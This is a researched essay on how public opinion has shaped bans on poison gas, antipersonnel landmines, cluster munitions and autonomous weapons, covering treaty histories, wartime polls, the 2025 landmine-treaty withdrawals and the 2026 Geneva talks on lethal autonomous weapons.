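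Other things had changed since the unanimous vote on the 1922 treaty. That treaty may have passed more easily because the delegation that negotiated it included a senator, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on weapons of mass destruction. Benjamin Cohen, an American diplomat, said in 1952 that by 1926 the country had been retreating into isolation and feared any treaty from Geneva, the seat of the League of Nations. Ratification also requires two-thirds of the senators present, so a minority could block the protocol. Still, the lobby did not get everything it wanted. Every administration between the wars supported the protocol, and the country behaved much as if it had ratified it.

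### Why armies did not gas each other in the Second World War

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, though it had ratified the 1925 protocol, and Japan, which had not, used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Nazi Germany murdered Jews with gas in its death camps in the later years of the Second World War. Yet no army in Europe used gas in battle, although Britain and Germany had both prepared to do so.

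Deterrence is the simplest explanation. In May 1942 Churchill publicly warned Hitler that Britain would answer gas with gas on German cities. The following month Roosevelt promised Japan "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it went on gassing the Chinese (*Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*, 1942). Fear of retaliation also restrained the Allies. When the head of the Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas in the Pacific in December 1943, an Army planner refused because Germany might then use it against the coming landings in France (American Heritage, *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II*, 1985). Germany also had practical reasons not to use gas. Its newest agents were not ready to deliver when war began, raw materials ran short, and its early victories made gas seem unnecessary (Legro, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, 2000).

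*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), compares gas with two other methods that governments condemned between the wars, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Each side could retaliate in all three, yet only the restraint on gas survived, which deterrence has trouble explaining. Legro argues that armed forces hold on to the methods that suit their idea of how to win. The Royal Air Force had built itself around strategic bombing and lobbied to start it. The British Army disliked gas, which complicated the battlefield and brought civilian chemists into military affairs. German commanders wanted to move fast, and gas slowed them down.

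The British response to accidents and provocations supports him. In 1942 the Army ignored good evidence that Japan was gassing Chinese troops, because India was vulnerable to a gas attack. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The gas killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, by Legro's account. The Allies covered up the accident, though they could have blamed Germany and used it as a pretext for using gas themselves.

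Legro's account gives public opinion a smaller role, though still some. In the summer of 1944, after German flying bombs had killed thousands of people in Britain, Churchill wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas. He asked his advisers to assess the idea without considering morality. They replied that gas would divert aircraft from better uses and invite retaliation, and he gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He evidently saw moral opinion as an obstacle, though the military advice alone might have stopped him.

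The political scientists Richard Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain why states have held back from using chemical and nuclear weapons, and that a moral norm also restrained them. Price has traced the taboo on gas to the Hague conference of 1899, where governments renounced gas shells before anyone had used them in a major war. In this view, the horror of gas does not fully explain the stigma, since flamethrowers are horrible too. An essay published by the American Legion (2013), which once fought ratification, attributes the taboo to campaigners, lucky timing, power politics and a growing habit of not using the weapon.

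### Americans and the gassing of Japan

The best test of the taboo account is the Pacific war after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan about 7,500, and Japan lacked the air power to use its agents against American troops beyond its home islands. Deterrence was therefore weak, and gas looked useful because an invasion of Japan seemed likely to kill a great many Americans.

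On 29 May 1945 George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed saturating the last pockets of Japanese resistance with gas, possibly mustard. He said that public opinion might be a problem but that the government could deal with it. In June the Chemical Warfare Service completed a plan to drop more than 56,000 tons of gas bombs on Japanese cities in fifteen days, as openDemocracy has described.

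In a September 1944 poll, 75 per cent of Americans disapproved of gassing the Japanese. Gallup asked again in March 1945, this time specifying that gas would shorten the Pacific war, and 65 per cent disapproved. By June, after the battle for Okinawa, disapproval had fallen to 54 per cent, according to the National WWII Museum. *Fallout* (2023), a chapter in a book on American attitudes to wartime enemies, gives a slightly different result for June, when Gallup asked about using gas if it would reduce American casualties: 40 per cent were in favour and almost 50 per cent against. In both accounts, opposition fell quickly as American soldiers died.

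Opposition on this scale was remarkable in a country that largely accepted the firebombing of Japanese cities. Army planners noticed that it was also conditional. In a June paper, they pointed to growing support for gas and wrote that "a program of education" would overcome the public's prejudice against it. An assistant secretary of war expected the public to start demanding its use. The planners may have been too optimistic, but they believed they could change public opinion.

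Roosevelt's stated policy was harder to get around. In June 1943 he promised that the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas first, and said that the general opinion of civilised mankind had outlawed it. Because everyone knew his view, some planners never developed the case for gas, American Heritage found. After his death Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, quoted the promise in arguing against Marshall. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles*, Truman rejected Marshall's idea, citing Roosevelt's policy, but American Heritage found no sign that Marshall took the plan to Truman. On either account, the pledge made a reversal politically difficult, since Truman would have had to publicly disown his late predecessor's promise.

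The polls also help to explain why opinion restrained gas and not the atomic bomb. A few days after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 85 per cent of Americans approved of them. *Fallout* attributes the contrast to ignorance of what an atomic bomb did. The gas poll also asked people to authorise an attack, while the atomic bomb poll asked about one that had apparently ended the war. The public had condemned gas for thirty years but had not had time to form a view of the bomb. In August 1950, with American-led forces close to defeat in Korea, Gallup found the public against using the bomb there by 60 per cent to 28.

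### Dead sheep, Vietnam and Nixon's decision

Truman withdrew the Geneva Protocol from the Senate in 1947, and few people noticed for nearly two decades. By 1960 the Defense Department was telling Congress that it saw no reason to make a special promise not to use chemical and biological weapons first.

The issue returned in Vietnam, where American forces sprayed herbicides over forests and crops and used a strong tear gas against people. In 1966 Hungary accused the United States at the United Nations of breaking the protocol, and American officials replied that it did not cover such agents. Accidents then gave Americans at home reason to worry. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the Army tested nerve gas at the nearby Dugway Proving Ground. In 1969 congressmen challenged a plan to send old gas weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic, and that July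 a nerve gas leak on Okinawa injured more than twenty Americans. In November Congress restricted the transport and open-air testing of such weapons.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons. He also reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal chemicals first, extended that promise to incapacitating ones, and said he would send the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate. The protests clearly made the existing policy harder to continue, but Nixon gave up little that the armed forces valued. His advisers considered biological weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear arms. He kept the stockpile of chemical weapons, as well as the tear gas and herbicides that had caused most of the protest.

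In 1971 William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Nixon that many members wanted to ratify the protocol without the exemption for tear gas and herbicides, or not to ratify it for the time being. The committee did nothing for three years. In December 1974 the Ford administration gave up the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases, and the first use of riot-control agents, except in defensive situations such as rescuing downed airmen. Six days later the Senate approved the protocol unanimously. Senators, who had withheld approval in 1926 to keep gas available, had this time withheld it to get a wider ban than Nixon had offered.

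The committee asked what would stop a later president from reversing these concessions. Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, answered that there would be no legal obstacle but that the political repercussions could be "extremely grave".

### Iraq's attacks and the 1993 convention

Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931. From 1983 it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and United Nations investigators confirmed the use of gas in 1984. That November the United States restored diplomatic relations with Iraq, which it preferred to Iran. The Security Council did not condemn Iraq by name until 1986 and imposed no penalty. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside Iraq, and killed several thousand people. The protocol covered war between states, and it was unclear whether it applied to a government that gassed its own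 citizens. The US Senate voted for sanctions in September, but the Reagan administration opposed the bill and it never became law.

Reagan instead called for an international conference. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq. Public revulsion may have made governments unwilling to defend the attacks, but it did not make them act against Iraq, a useful partner whose victims were mostly Iranian. No Western leader seems to have lost office or votes over this failure to act.

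The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993, filled most of the gaps in the older treaty. Members may not develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. They must declare and destroy any they have, and inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants. The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so it allows chlorine for cleaning water but bans it in bombs.

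Public pressure does not explain why the ban came in 1993. The Cold War had ended, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks. The American chemical industry, which had helped to defeat the earlier ban in 1926, now had a commercial reason to support one, because companies in countries outside the convention would face export restrictions. Manufacturers helped to shape the inspection rules and then lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

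Nearly every state has joined the 1993 convention, but some have broken its rules. In August 2013 Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. As the radio programme BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* observed, President Obama had warned the Syrian government against using such weapons when the war had already killed an estimated 60,000 people by other means. After the attack, the British parliament voted against military action, and polls found that more Americans opposed air strikes than supported them. Voters who think gas is uniquely wrong may still not want to fight to punish its use. Syria joined the convention under a deal that Russia brokered, gave up the stocks it declared, and later used gas again. In 2018 Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent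 chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

### Whether weapon taboos hold when the weapon looks useful

In January 2023 Allison and colleagues tested Americans' aversion to particular weapons with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which researchers randomly vary several features of each option to see how much each one matters. They recruited 1,046 adults through an online platform. In the scenario, Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships. Each strike had a randomly chosen target country, weapon, chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Respondents saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair.

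| Change in the strike | Effect on average approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95 per cent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
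| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

All the effects except the one for cyber weapons are statistically significant. Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the main influence on support, and 71 per cent of respondents said casualties were very important. But switching from a conventional to a chemical weapon lowered approval slightly more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" did.

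Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain this. About 87 per cent expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and almost the same share expected one after a chemical strike. But the researchers did not ask how severe the counterattack would be, and the generals of 1943 had worried specifically about retaliation with gas. The experiment also cannot show whether public aversion led to the treaties or resulted from them, since respondents had grown up in a country that had long since renounced chemical weapons.

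Nuclear weapons are a useful check because no treaty binding the United States bans them and surveys about them go back further. Earlier experiments found little sign of a taboo. In one from 2013 that Allison and colleagues discuss, Americans preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one that was less likely to work. In another from 2017, a majority would have backed nuclear strikes that killed two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, respondents rejected a nuclear strike with a high chance of success in favour of another strike with a moderate chance 76 per cent of the time.

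The experiments' designs explain some of this difference. In the newer experiment, people had several alternatives to nuclear weapons, the imaginary enemies had nuclear weapons of their own, and no American lives depended directly on the choice. In the Iranian scenario, 20,000 soldiers' lives were at stake, which resembles the situation in June 1945, when support for using gas was growing because it might spare American troops. Aversion to a type of weapon looks strong when there is another way to do the job, and much weaker when people believe their own soldiers will die without it.

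Findings also differ on which weapon people dislike most. In a 2023 study, Smetana and colleagues found Americans more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, possibly because they associate gas with "rogue" states. Blair and colleagues concluded that many people who say they believe in the taboo against chemical weapons are insincere.

### The four questions

Nobody polled Americans in 1926, so their revulsion at gas has to be inferred from newspapers and speeches. Wartime polls are better evidence, and they show that the majority against using gas shrank when people were asked about using it to save lives. Today more than two-thirds of Americans strongly support a ban on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while less than a third strongly support a ban on cluster munitions.

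The influence of public opinion depended on who made the decision and how much opinion could hurt them. Senators in 1926 had more to fear from the American Legion and the chemical industry than from voters with a general dislike of gas. Roosevelt had committed himself publicly, so a reversal would have damaged him or his successor. Nixon and Ford needed the votes of two-thirds of a Senate that had turned against the Vietnam War, while Saddam Hussein did not need anyone's vote.

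The treaties against poison gas grew stronger over time. Between 1986 and 1999 more than a dozen governments, including Britain and France, withdrew all or part of their reservations to the 1925 protocol. Gas attacks continued, but the large-scale ones since 1918 have been in Africa, the Middle East and East Asia, mostly against people who could not retaliate with gas.

Military considerations are a strong rival explanation for restraint in the use of gas. Many officers thought gas inferior to high explosive, and those who feared it were worried about retaliation. Nuclear weapons later made gas less necessary. A study by Horowitz and Narang, cited by Allison and colleagues, found that states seeking weapons of mass destruction for deterrence lose much of their interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones. The best evidence that public opinion made a difference comes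 from the Pacific in 1945, when retaliation was a small risk and the Army's top general wanted to use gas. Even there, the war ended before anyone had to choose between the pledge and an invasion. Landmines are a harder test of public opinion's influence, because many armies considered them useful when their governments agreed to give them up.

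## Landmines: the 1997 ban and the withdrawals since 2025

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on it or trips a wire. Mines were cheap and could guard ground without soldiers there to watch it, and in the early 1990s most armies stocked them. On 3 December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning them. Campaigners have since cited the treaty as proof that public pressure can abolish a weapon in ordinary military use. In 2025 five of its members, all on or near Russia's border, gave notice that they would withdraw.

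### How the campaign worked

Surgeons produced much of the early evidence of the harm mines caused. The International Committee of the Red Cross ran hospitals for casualties of the wars in Afghanistan and Cambodia, and in 1991 two of its doctors, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, described several hundred mine patients in the *British Medical Journal*. People who had stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or a leg, and the blast drove soil into the wound. People who had picked one up lost hands or eyes. The Red Cross later estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. This was a rough extrapolation from countries where hardly anybody kept count, but it gave newspapers a figure to print. Many of the victims were farmers and children hurt after the fighting had moved on, so generals could not easily defend the injuries as a necessary part of battle.

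In October 1992 six charities with experience of mined countries founded a joint campaign, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). They included Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, whose members were hard to dismiss as pacifists. The campaign asked for a total ban, which was easier to explain than rules on how mines were fused and fenced. National groups lobbied their own governments. Newspapers printed photographs of amputees, and survivors came to the conferences, so diplomats had to defend mines in front of people who had lost legs to them. In 1994 the president of the Red Cross, which usually avoids public campaigns, also called for a ban.

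Governments first took the landmine issue to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, where any member could block a decision. The talks ended in May 1996 with amended rules requiring, for example, that mines be detectable and that those scattered from a distance destroy themselves. That July the Arms Control Association's *In Pursuit of a Global Ban on Landmines* (1996) concluded that the talks had failed to stem the crisis and that American policy was now an obstacle.

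Canada then changed the forum by inviting sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996 to discuss next steps. Lloyd Axworthy, the foreign minister, closed the meeting by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated, which surprised many delegates. A state that wanted exceptions could no longer stop the others, because governments joined the talks by endorsing the aim of a ban, and a two-thirds majority was enough to settle the text at the final session in Oslo. The deadline also gave campaigners in each country a date by which to demand an answer from their government.

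Diana, Princess of Wales, made the subject famous. In January 1997 she walked in a visor and body armour along a cleared lane in an Angolan minefield, and a junior minister in Britain's Conservative government reportedly called her a loose cannon. In August she met survivors in Bosnia. She died on 31 August, the day before the Oslo talks opened. Her part is easy to exaggerate, since Canada had set its deadline before she went to Angola, and Britain changed its policy in May 1997 after Labour won an election promising to ban mines. Her visits probably mattered most by drawing public attention to mines, so that for a few months governments that might have quietly stayed away had to explain themselves to people who normally ignored arms talks.

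### Members, stockpiles and casualties

The treaty took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. Membership reached 166 in 2025. By then 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), and only Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadline and still held stocks.

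The campaign's monitors recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, the lowest total. Casualties then rose to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, when about 84 per cent were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These counts include casualties from unexploded shells and home-made mines. Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, so the rise is weak evidence that members are breaking their promises. Factory-made antipersonnel mines hurt 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020.

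### Why the United States stayed out

Polls in the 1990s found that most Americans also favoured a ban. In 1994 President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of mines. In 1996 fifteen retired generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, endorsed a ban in a newspaper advertisement, and in 1997 more than half the Senate co-sponsored a bill against new deployments.

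At Oslo, however, Clinton's negotiators asked for an exception for Korea, where American and South Korean troops relied on minefields to slow an invasion from the north. They also wanted to keep antipersonnel mines that protected anti-tank mines, and to delay some obligations for nine years. The other governments refused, and on 17 September 1997 Clinton said he would not sign. The serving military chiefs opposed the treaty, and a minority of senators could again have blocked it. A president could also expect blame if he overruled the chiefs and American soldiers later died in Korea, but he would lose few votes by disappointing the majority in the polls, because hardly anyone voted on landmines.

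The United States nevertheless acted for years much like a member, as it had with the Geneva Protocol. It suspended exports in 1992. Abramson (2026) points out in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that it made no new mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for clearance. Stigma may explain some of this, but so may the kind of wars it fought. In Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001, American troops were mostly hunting insurgents, who used buried explosives against them.

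US landmine policy has changed with almost every president since 2014. In June 2014 the Obama administration banned production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines and promised to work towards joining the treaty, as Just Security reported at the time. It later limited use to Korea. On 31 January 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper reversed both limits, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). President Biden restored them in June 2022 and ruled out transfers, but in November 2024 he sent the mines to Ukraine.

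On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden policy. His memo, published by the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Pentagon, describes mines as a "force multiplier" that lets fewer troops hold off a larger enemy. Commanders may authorise them in any country, but only in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Hegseth kept one old restriction, that any mine American forces use must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it. Ordnance experts have long warned that such mechanisms often fail, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

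In March 2026 weapons experts reported that American aircraft had scattered anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz in Iran, according to the Quaker lobby group FCNL. The 1997 treaty does not cover anti-tank mines. On 3 April Human Rights Watch wrote to Hegseth to ask what had happened and which policy applied (*US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran*, 2026).

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Russia and the United States had opposed a ban in the Convention on Conventional Weapons, so Norway did what Canada had done for landmines and sought a treaty outside it. Norway invited 49 governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them agreed to conclude a ban by the end of the following year. Governments signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions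 in December 2008. Campaigners have since tried the same method against autonomous weapons.

The United States did not sign this treaty either, though it has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes this to the stigma against the weapon and objects to the Pentagon's plan to invest in cluster munitions again. Despite the stigma, the United States gave its old stocks to Ukraine in 2023. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than the year before, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026).

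### Five withdrawals and a suspension

Lithuania's parliament voted in 2024 to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. No state had left a humanitarian arms treaty before, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, though he added that his country faced no immediate military threat.

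The parliaments approved withdrawal by wide margins. Latvia's voted 66 to 14 in April and Lithuania's 107 to none in May. Finland's voted 157 to 18 in June (Opanasenko, *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the United Nations on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026. After Lebanon joined that spring, the convention had 162 members.

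Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a member withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Its lawyers argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, since Ukraine had signed after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 not to use force against it. The campaign replied that governments had written the treaty for wartime and had allowed no exceptions. By then Ukraine had American mines, and monitors had found growing signs that it was using them.

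In December 2025 the other members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", Abramson reported, but they imposed no penalty. They expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, a word that New Zealand and four Latin American countries thought too weak. A writer for Responsible Statecraft calls Ukraine's suspension by far the most serious threat to the treaty. This judgment is sound, because the five withdrawing states followed the rules for leaving, whereas a promise that members can suspend once a war starts constrains them very little.

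### Whether opinion or leaders moved first

Finnish opinion on joining NATO changed within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At the end of February 2022, while the government was still undecided, a poll for the broadcaster Yle found 53 per cent in favour, compared with 28 per cent in a newspaper poll the month before. Policy on mines changed much more slowly. In June 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. In October 2024 Finland and its Nordic neighbours reaffirmed their commitment to the mine ban treaty in a joint statement at the United Nations.

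The push to leave came the following month, when a group of lawmakers and former defence and foreign affairs officials launched a citizens' initiative. More than 50,000 people signed it, enough to bring the proposal before parliament, according to The European Correspondent's *We want our mines back*. The signatures, from a little under 1% of Finns, show that some people cared a good deal, but not what the rest of the country thought.

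The Social Democrats and the Centre Party said they would rely on the military's assessment, while the Greens opposed withdrawal, the newspaper Suomenmaa reported. The government finished its review in March 2025 and never published it. SaferGlobe complained in its *Statement on the Finnish government proposal to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that ministers had decided before any proper democratic debate. In the formal consultation held after the decision, authorities, companies and security associations supported leaving and most charities opposed it, according to the foreign ministry's summary (Ulkoministeriö, *Lausuntoyhteenveto*, 2025).

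Erkki Tuomioja, a former Finnish foreign minister, accepted that a strong movement wanted to leave the treaty but thought its reasons were more political than military. Political reasons can go beyond winning votes. In *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, published by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI) in November 2026, Anna Savolainen lists political changes in the United States and Finland as factors in the decision, along with Finland's population and economy. She puts most weight on new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine.

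Ministers seem to have led the move to leave the ban in the Baltic states. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024. Their commander said mines did little against mechanised infantry and other weapons worked better. In December 2024 the head of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that there was currently no need to leave. Three months later both countries' defence ministers recommended leaving. By then Donald Trump had returned to the White House, and doubts about American protection had grown.

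The withdrawals do not look like cases of a mass public forcing reluctant governments to act. In Finland, a prominent minority moved before the government did, and in the Baltic states, ministers moved before their generals had publicly changed their minds. Only polling the same population with the same question about mines before and after 2022 could show whether the rest of the public had shifted first. The timing does suggest that leaders expected little resistance, since Finland's government announced its decision twelve days before nationwide local elections.

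### The four questions

Support for the ban in the 1990s was broad but mostly mild. The campaign turned it into pressure on governments through a few thousand committed people and Diana, Princess of Wales. In 2025 the campaign had much weaker resources. More than 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition against the withdrawals, not many more than had signed an initiative in Finland alone to leave the treaty. An appeal from 101 Nobel laureates did not prevent any of the withdrawals.

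The decision-makers had also changed. In 1997 foreign ministers decided, and many of them risked embarrassment at home if their country did not join the signing in Ottawa. In the United States the president decided, and he needed his generals' support more than that of the campaign against landmines. By 2025 the decision lay with parliaments in countries that feared Russia, and members who voted to leave the treaty had little reason to worry about losing their seats.

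Most members have kept the ban, and it still causes difficulties for the countries that left. Finland plans to buy a million mines for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). The army wants to buy at home partly because most of its partners still belong to the treaty and so cannot make or sell mines. Savolainen also expects trouble in joint defence with Sweden, which interprets its obligations strictly.

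The main rival explanation is that governments gave up a weapon they hardly needed. Most of the 122 states that signed in 1997 faced no threat of invasion by land. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas, which had hostile borders or large armies to supply, stayed out. The withdrawals came when the threat returned, as one would expect if the campaign had collected promises from states that lost little by making them.

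Campaigners reply that mines never had much military value. A 1996 study for the Red Cross reviewed their use in 26 conflicts and found little evidence that they had decided the outcome of any. More than fifty military officers endorsed its conclusions. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, considers it highly unlikely that leaving the treaty will bring a significant military advantage. Earlier advice from the Latvian, Estonian and Finnish forces also supports the campaigners, but it helps the sceptics too, because a ban on a weapon that generals do not want is a weak test of public opinion's influence.

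The war in Ukraine has made it harder for campaigners to argue that mines are militarily useless. The foreign affairs committee of Finland's parliament concluded that weapons once thought obsolete, including mines, remain effective. The Latvian commander's point about mechanised infantry also carries less weight if Russia attacks with small groups on foot, as it often has in Ukraine. The campaigners' other argument, that mines harm civilians, does not depend on mines being useless. It persuaded governments when the victims were farmers in Angola and Cambodia, but had much less effect on governments that were thinking about their own territory.

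Finland is the best evidence that the ban constrained an army. It stayed out in 1997 because its defence plans relied on mines. In 2004 it announced that it would join, and it prepared substitutes before doing so in 2012. It then destroyed more than a million mines and kept some for training. If mine production begins on schedule, the Finnish army will have gone about sixteen years without a usable stock, although Finland shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia.

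## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

In October 2012 a group of charities and peace organisations met in New York and formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which they launched in London the following April. Human Rights Watch coordinated it, and its founders included Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Veterans of the landmine campaign tried to repeat its success with a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which hardly existed yet, before armies came to depend on them. The coalition has since grown to more than 250 organisations, but at the end of 2026 governments had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

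### The talks in Geneva and the votes in New York

In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, the forum that had failed to ban landmines, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Talks began in Geneva the next year, and a group of government experts has led them since 2017. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the group adopted the principle in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

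A review conference in December 2021 failed to agree on negotiations. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International called it "a car crash" (Fortune, 2021). Two years later the members gave the experts until 2026 to draw up elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Under the consensus rule, any one of the convention's 128 members can still block a decision. The convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003.

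Campaigners and friendly governments also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons there since 2023. The 2026 figures in the table come from the Assembly's disarmament committee, and the others from the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
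| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

These majorities overstate support for a ban. The resolutions are not binding, and the 2026 text called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. The campaign counted 98 governments that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

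### How campaigners use polls

Campaigners have commissioned polls and published them shortly before governments meet. In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns for a treaty, released a survey in which 94 per cent of the Britons questioned wanted governments to control AI weapons by treaty. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Like the American polls about "limits", the survey asked about a proposal that few people would reject.

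Governments also took different positions in countries where public opinion was similar. In September 2025, France and Germany were among 42 members of the convention that declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations, but Britain was not.

The United States is a clearer case. It voted for the General Assembly resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, a change Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration and to geopolitical tension. Surveys show no comparable swing in American opinion, and in Gallup's 2025 poll more Americans still opposed developing the weapons than supported it.

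### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts finished their report early on 5 September 2026. It affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it included restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final version dropped references to design and development, predictability and traceability, and ethical considerations. It also covered only international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, whereas earlier drafts had covered international law as a whole.

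In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on a protocol, to finish in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian diplomat who was due to chair the relevant committee then proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. A majority backed the 2028 proposal during the week, but by Thursday evening opponents had disputed every operative part of it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes the concessions that supporters made overnight from Friday to Saturday. They first replaced the word "protocol" with wording for an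 instrument presumed to be one, and then with wording for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

The members finally agreed that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only when the drafting ends whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that Coyle, now at Human Rights Watch, called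 it "disappointing".

### What the main powers want

A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position hardened in the six months before September 2026. According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, the United States favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that existing law already governs the conduct of war, and formally approached at least six countries for support. American diplomats have also argued that human judgment and control help a state comply with the law but that the law does not require them.

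Russia also says existing law is enough, and its delegates reportedly told others in November that they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. India backed the American preference for guidelines. In the expert group, it wanted a narrow definition covering only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves.

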